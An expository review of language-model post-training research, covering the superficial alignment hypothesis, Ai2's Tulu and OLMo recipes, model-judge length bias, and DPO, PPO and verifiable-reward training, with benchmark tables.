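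This is good evidence that a thousand carefully prepared examples can turn a strong base model into a pleasant assistant, but much weaker evidence about the model's abilities. The prompts were mostly open-ended requests, with no maths or code benchmark, and an evaluator can prefer an answer for its style without checking every fact. The 43% also includes ties, so GPT-4 won most comparisons.

### Which Tulu results fit the hypothesis

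The base-model comparison fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability, models with more pretraining should stay ahead after identical tuning, and they did. The knowledge results at 65B fit even better, because tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples produced no measurable gain in knowledge on MMLU. With five example questions in the prompt, untuned LLaMA 65B scored 63.3, slightly above all three tuned versions under the same conditions (60.8 to 62.8).

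Some of the losses also seem to come from format. The 7B model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 37.4 on BBH when it had to answer directly, but 3.3 when it had to write out its reasoning first. It could evidently do many of the tasks, but training on very short answers seems to have left it unable to use the longer form. But the 13B version did badly both ways, so format can't be the whole explanation.

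The maths result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The GSM8K prompt already contained eight problems with worked solutions, so the untuned model had examples of the answer format, yet it got only 14.5% right. After training on chain-of-thought data, it got 40.0% right with the same prompt, a gain of about 25 points that learning the format can't easily explain.

But the model had probably been trained on problems from the same source. Wang and colleagues took their chain-of-thought data from Google's Flan collection, and *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists GSM8K among the nine datasets that supplied Flan's worked explanations. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) also counts GSM8K as "held-in", meaning that its training problems were used in instruction tuning. *Orca* (2023) reports that the pool contained about 150,000 examples without demonstrations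 in the prompt. Tulu's 100,000 examples were a sample from the Flan pool, and a random sample would almost certainly include many GSM8K problems.

These would be training problems, not the test problems, so the result isn't cheating. But the jump to 40.0 shows the effect of practising one kind of problem, and is only weak evidence about reasoning in general. The result still counts somewhat against the hypothesis, because extensive practice taught the model something that eight worked solutions did not. When the models had to answer without writing out any working, the score rose only from 7.0 to 12.5, so most of the improvement was in writing out the steps.

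There is some evidence of a broader effect. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed only the chain-of-thought data from the training mixture of a 3-billion-parameter T5. The model's score on BBH with written reasoning fell from 33.9 to 18.2, even though BBH was not in the training data. Part of this drop may again be due to format, since Kim and colleagues found that small models often skip the reasoning even when the prompt asks for it. Training on ShareGPT, which was not designed to teach maths, also raised LLaMA 13B's GSM8K score to 27.0, but the 7B model's score went from 10.0 to 9.5.

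The smallest model's results are also a problem for the strict form of the hypothesis. Five example questions raised untuned LLaMA 7B's MMLU score only from 31.5 to 33.8, whereas fine-tuning on the Tulu mixture raised it to 44.8 with no examples. Either the model learned something from the mixture, or it already had knowledge that five examples could not bring out.

Wang and colleagues did not discuss the hypothesis by name. They cited LIMA among the claims that open models could match ChatGPT, and wrote that different datasets can "uncover or enhance" particular skills, which is compatible with both views. They were more definite about a related paper by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, which had argued that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copy its style but not its substance. They took the large differences between datasets as a sign that imitation could bring real improvements if the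 data covered enough skills. The conclusion that Tulu counts against the superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore an inference from the group's results, which support it only in part.

### The dispute after 2023

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 5, for example, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but they saw no early plateau of the kind a purely stylistic change would produce.

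They also used GPT-4o to sort the models' wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training data grew. In another experiment, they trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time, presumably because they read more like a chatbot's.

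This is convincing evidence against the idea that a few examples bring a model to its best performance. But Zhou and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that a small set could "sufficiently tune" a model, and they did not define "sufficiently". Raghavendra and colleagues also found that better base models stayed ahead at every amount of training data, as the hypothesis would predict.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, called the hypothesis wrong in his 2025 Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He objected mainly to the word "superficial", because post-training with different data or with reinforcement learning can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score far higher on hard maths, which changes what the model can do for a user. His team, for example, raised the average score of a small Ai2 model from 35 to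 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

Lambert nevertheless thinks that post-training mostly draws out behaviour already latent in the base model. His best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths prompts could beat supervised training on millions of worked solutions. So few prompts are unlikely to teach a model maths from nothing. He concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is really new. This is a serious gap in both positions, because a skill learned in post-training and one that was latent until then can produce the same test scores.

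Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that their internal representations differed mostly in the last layers, which suggests a largely superficial change. But when they trained only part of a 7B model on maths, updating the middle layers worked best, with 37.5% on GSM8K against 28% for a standard method that spreads the updates over all layers.

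Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined the terms. They propose to measure how much information someone must add to a base model to make it good at a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ

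The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many tasks that are complex without a model. A program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed examples to train on, or a small set of extra weights. This puts the main arguments for the hypothesis on one scale.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring Olmo3 32B, an Ai2 base model, to 72.2% on GSM8K, where the untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer the 2024 critique, arguing that a good score may need very little added information even if the best possible score needs a lot. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, the GSM8K score levelled off only with programs of around 6 gigabytes. After post-training, a program of about a kilobyte was enough, though the post-training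 data had included GSM8K's training problems.

The definition makes the argument clearer but doesn't settle it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a "small" program or a "high" score, and their measurements are only upper bounds on program length, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Program length also ignores computing time. A few lines of code that made a model practise maths for a month would count as a short program, even if most people would say the model had learned a great deal.

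The answer also depends on the base model. The eight worked problems in the Tulu study's prompt would probably compress to a few thousand bits as well, and LLaMA 13B scored 14.5% with them. Olmo3 32B, which is larger and more than two years newer, scored 72.2% with a program of similar length.

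## Judging outputs, preference tuning and open training pipelines (2023–2026)

Most requests to an assistant, unlike maths problems and multiple-choice questions, have no definite answer. To score open-ended answers in the first Tulu study, Wang and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models. Each model answered the 805 requests in the AlpacaEval test, 252 of which came from the Self-Instruct paper. GPT-4 then compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, and the model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

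The win rates ranked the models very differently from the benchmark scores. Of the twelve datasets, chain-of-thought data had given LLaMA 13B its highest average on the five ability benchmarks, yet that model won only 6.0% of its comparisons. The 13B model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5%, compared with 61.8% for Tulu 65B, although Tulu 65B scored higher on all five benchmarks.

Across the 13B models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in the answers. The correlation can't show whether GPT-4, as the judge, favored long, varied answers for their own sake or because they were better. For example, training on GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca prompts instead of text-davinci-003's raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. GPT-4's answers are longer, averaging 162 tokens against 65, but they are probably better too. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4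 was merely counting tokens, but they concluded that win rates should be only one part of a broader evaluation.

They also had 18 Ai2 researchers and University of Washington students check answers to 332 requests. The raters accepted an answer if it did what the request asked, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They accepted 72.3% of answers from a 65B model trained only on the human-written datasets, and 68.7% from Tulu 7B. GPT-4 ranked the two models in the opposite order, with win rates of 43.4% for the 65B model and 48.6% for Tulu 7B. Wang and colleagues took this as further evidence that pairwise comparison can hide a model's faults. This evidence is rather weak because the gap in acceptance is only 12 answers out of 332, which could easily be chance. People and GPT-4 agreed where the differences were larger, ranking ChatGPT above Tulu 65B and Tulu 65B above Tulu 7B.

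### Correcting for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for the length problem. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the request, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98, according to the preference-tuning paper *RainbowPO* (2024).

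The correction is incomplete, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits. Changing the limit, without further training, moved the model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

Ai2 later compared judges with people directly in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), collecting four human judgments on each pair of answers from a pool of 16 models. The final procedure, which mostly used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, agreed with people 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with one another 67% of the time. For fact-checking and open questions, measuring similarity to a human-written answer worked better than using a judge. High agreement doesn't rule out a length bias, since people tend to prefer longer answers too.

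These biases matter for training as well as evaluation, because developers increasingly use judges' choices as training data.

### Preference data, reward models and DPO

Preference data, unlike instruction data, contains two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which is better. The label can come from a person, a model judge or votes on a website.

One way to use such data is to train a reward model, which gives any response a score r. For a prompt x with a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, training minimizes

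L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are 3 and 1, for example, the reward model gives the actual choice a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. The main model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discourages it from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

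Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. It uses almost the same loss, but replaces the score with a measure of how much more likely the response has become during training:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of its starting state, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. The two models start out identical, so the initial value is σ(0) = 0.5. If the chosen response becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with β at 0.1, the value rises to only 0.53, so the loss keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. DPO needs much less compute than PPO because the model doesn't have to write new responses during training. But it therefore learns only from a fixed set of responses and gets no feedback on its own latest mistakes.

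### Tulu 2: better chat, mixed results elsewhere

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) added DPO to the Tulu recipe. Wang is the second of eleven authors, all marked as equal contributors. The team first revised the instruction data, reducing it from 490,445 examples to 326,154 while adding newer sets such as LIMA's. With LLaMA-2 as the base model, the new mixture raised the average score from 47.8 to 54.2 at 7B but only from 71.5 to 72.4 at 70B. The maths score fell at every size. The team attributes this to using fewer examples from the chain-of-thought data, which they confirm contained GSM8K's training problems.

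They then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from various models. Each cell below shows the score before and after DPO.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
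| Languages (TyDiQA) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average of all seven tests | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO greatly improved the models' win rates on AlpacaEval and left their knowledge almost unchanged. The size of the win-rate gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and judged the test. The 70B model's answers also became 40% longer, and this version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also judged, the 7B model's score fell from 6.30 to 6.27 out of 10, though the larger models improved.

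TyDiQA scores dropped sharply at the two larger model sizes. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the mostly English training data. Longer answers may also have contributed, as in the first Tulu study.

### Tulu 2.5: data against algorithm

The follow-up, known as Tulu 2.5, tested which parts of preference training matter most. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, with Wang again the second author, started from Tulu 2 13B and used DPO to train a separate model on each of 14 preference datasets. They measured six groups of abilities with 11 benchmarks. These are some of the results:

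| Preference data (source of the labels) | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 (people) | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange (web votes) | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer (people) | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF (people) | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
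| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Truthfulness and instruction following improved most. Factual knowledge scores hardly changed, staying between 54.7 and 55.7 for all 14 datasets, which suggests that preference tuning teaches few new facts. Dataset size mattered little, as HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF, which is 17 times larger. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate qualities such as helpfulness and honesty separately, and Ivison and colleagues found that averaging these ratings worked better than using one overall rating. For UltraFeedback, averaging added 0.7 points.

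Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data also raised scores by 0.7 points on average across five datasets. PPO did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (by 2.5). The safety gain came from one dataset, the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO reduced safety less than DPO did and scored 12.1 points higher. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly worse for safety on average.

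The choice of data therefore mattered much more than the algorithm. Average scores for the 14 datasets differed by up to 9.5 points, or by up to 4.8 without the two Chatbot Arena sets, which badly damaged safety.

Better reward models had little effect on the final model's average score. Adding more varied training data to the 13B reward model raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the final model's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone raised the average to 62.8, mainly by improving maths. With this larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the maths score could rise from 46% to 62%, so PPO was useful for improving a single skill. Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model, but noted that a 13B one did almost as well.

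### HyPER: when to ask people

Human labels are expensive, and the Tulu 2.5 results show that they aren't always better than GPT-4's. HyPER, a project led by Lester James Miranda at Ai2, is designed to use human labels only where they help. Wang worked on the method and made it a chapter of his dissertation.

HyPER starts from comparisons labeled by both humans and AI. The team built a dataset of these, MultiPref, using annotators who had passed a qualification test. A performance prediction model estimates how well a combination of human and AI labels would work for training. A routing strategy then uses these predictions to assign each comparison to people or a model. Wang describes the aim as optimizing both data quality and the efficiency of collection.

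The dissertation tests HyPER on RewardBench and with DPO. The DPO test matters because a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better final model in Tulu 2.5.

For Tulu 3, Lambert and colleagues took a simpler approach and had GPT-4o label their preference data. They also took the prompts from MultiPref and two other datasets and generated new responses and labels with their own pipeline. DPO worked better with the new versions than with the originals, but this does not show that GPT-4o's labels were better than the human ones, because the responses had changed too.

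### The Tulu 3 recipe

Nathan Lambert led Tulu 3, and Wang was one of its many co-authors. The models start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and go through four stages.

**Collecting prompts.** The team surveyed public datasets and generated new prompts for skills that needed more data. It credited the first Tulu study with showing that targeted data helps. The generation method resembles Self-Instruct, but the prompts are written from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented people, such as a machine learning researcher, to make the prompts varied. For requests with checkable constraints, like a required number of paragraphs, GPT-4o expanded 33 hand-written examples into almost 30,000. The team also searched for overlaps with its benchmarks and removed 11.3% of the examples in one maths dataset.

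**Instruction tuning.** The final mixture has 939,344 prompts. 8B Llama models trained on it had an average benchmark score of 60.1, against 48.3 for those trained on the Tulu 2 mixture. Removing the maths data lowered the GSM8K score from 76.2 to 64.1, and removing the data from invented personas lowered the score on IFEval, a test of checkable constraints, from 72.8 to 53.6. In both cases most other scores changed little.

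To build Tulu 3's preference data for DPO, the team had four models respond to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. Including responses from the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 model itself improved the results. The team trained the 8B model on about 271,000 such pairs, using a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length to reduce the bias toward long answers.

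DPO's lower compute requirement was a major reason for choosing it, although the choice seems to go against Tulu 2.5's advice. In a comparison with little tuning, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

**RLVR.** The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer. For a GSM8K problem, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one. The reward is

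v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise

and PPO maximizes v minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. There were about 30,000 prompts, half of them from the training sets of GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, and half with checkable constraints. Adding a reward model's score to the program's made the results worse.

The averages after each stage are below. The 405B column uses a slightly different set of tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

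| Stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 60.6 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| + DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| + RLVR | 65.1 | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 62.9 | 74.1 | 79.0 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement after instruction tuning. It raised the 8B model's MATH score from 31.5 to 42.0 and its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, but its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

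RLVR had smaller and narrower effects. At 8B, it raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. These gains may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the final 8B checkpoint by its results on MATH and IFEval. The largest gain was at 405B, where MATH rose from 59.9 to 67.3 after only 75 steps. About half of that gain reversed a loss during DPO, since the model had scored 63.4 after instruction tuning. The score hadn't levelled off when the team stopped for lack of computing power.

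Lambert and colleagues also kept a second set of benchmarks that they did not look at during development. The full recipe still raised the 8B average on these, from 29.9 to 32.4. But the final 8B model scored 24.3 on kinds of constraints missing from IFEval, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, compared with 82.4 on IFEval. It had evidently learned to satisfy the constraints it had practised much better than constraints in general. Other models showed a similar gap.

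Tulu 3 also lost its lead over Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct on the unseen tests, scoring 34.2 to Llama's 36.4 at 8B and 47.2 to 51.3 at 70B. Meta may have used some of these benchmarks during development, so the comparison could be unfair to Tulu. But these results are a good reason to doubt that Tulu 3 was the better model overall.

### From Tulu to OLMo

Tulu 3's post-training was open, but it started from Llama models, whose pretraining data Meta had not released. Ai2's OLMo models made the pretraining data open as well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a post-training recipe for OLMo 2 that is based on Tulu 3's, with more emphasis on permissively licensed data and a longer RLVR stage. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Wang co-led post-training for OLMo while at Ai2.

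*Olmo 3* (2025) introduced Ai2's next family of models, at 7B and 32B parameters. It kept the order of instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but split the recipe into a "Think" version that reasons at length and an "Instruct" version for conversation. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7B Instruct version uses about 260,000 preference pairs, including some judged by a GPT model. The final reinforcement learning stage has about 105,000 prompts, over three times as many as Tulu 3. It replaces PPO with a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

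A third version, RL-Zero, skips instruction tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so researchers can study what reinforcement learning can do without any instruction data. In November 2026, *Represented but misread* (2026) was using all three versions, along with OLMo 2, to follow how post-training changes a model's use of what it already represents. One reason for choosing these models was that Ai2 had published the training data and the checkpoints from each stage.

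### Wang's research agenda

In the last chapter of his 2025 dissertation, Wang sets out four directions for future work: improving and expanding data at scale, automated verification, fair and responsible data practices, and data for interactions that involve more than text.

Automated verification would extend the approach behind RLVR. Tulu 3's programs could check a number or count paragraphs, and Lambert and colleagues left more complex checks to later work. A program that recognizes good advice or a good letter is much harder to write. For these requests, developers still depend on people or model judges, with the biases that Wang's group found in 2023.

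Tulu 2 used all 114,046 examples in its processed version of ShareGPT. The Tulu 3 team dropped ShareGPT because the users who shared those conversations had never agreed to their use in training. The team replaced it with WildChat, another collection of real conversations, which had a clear license.
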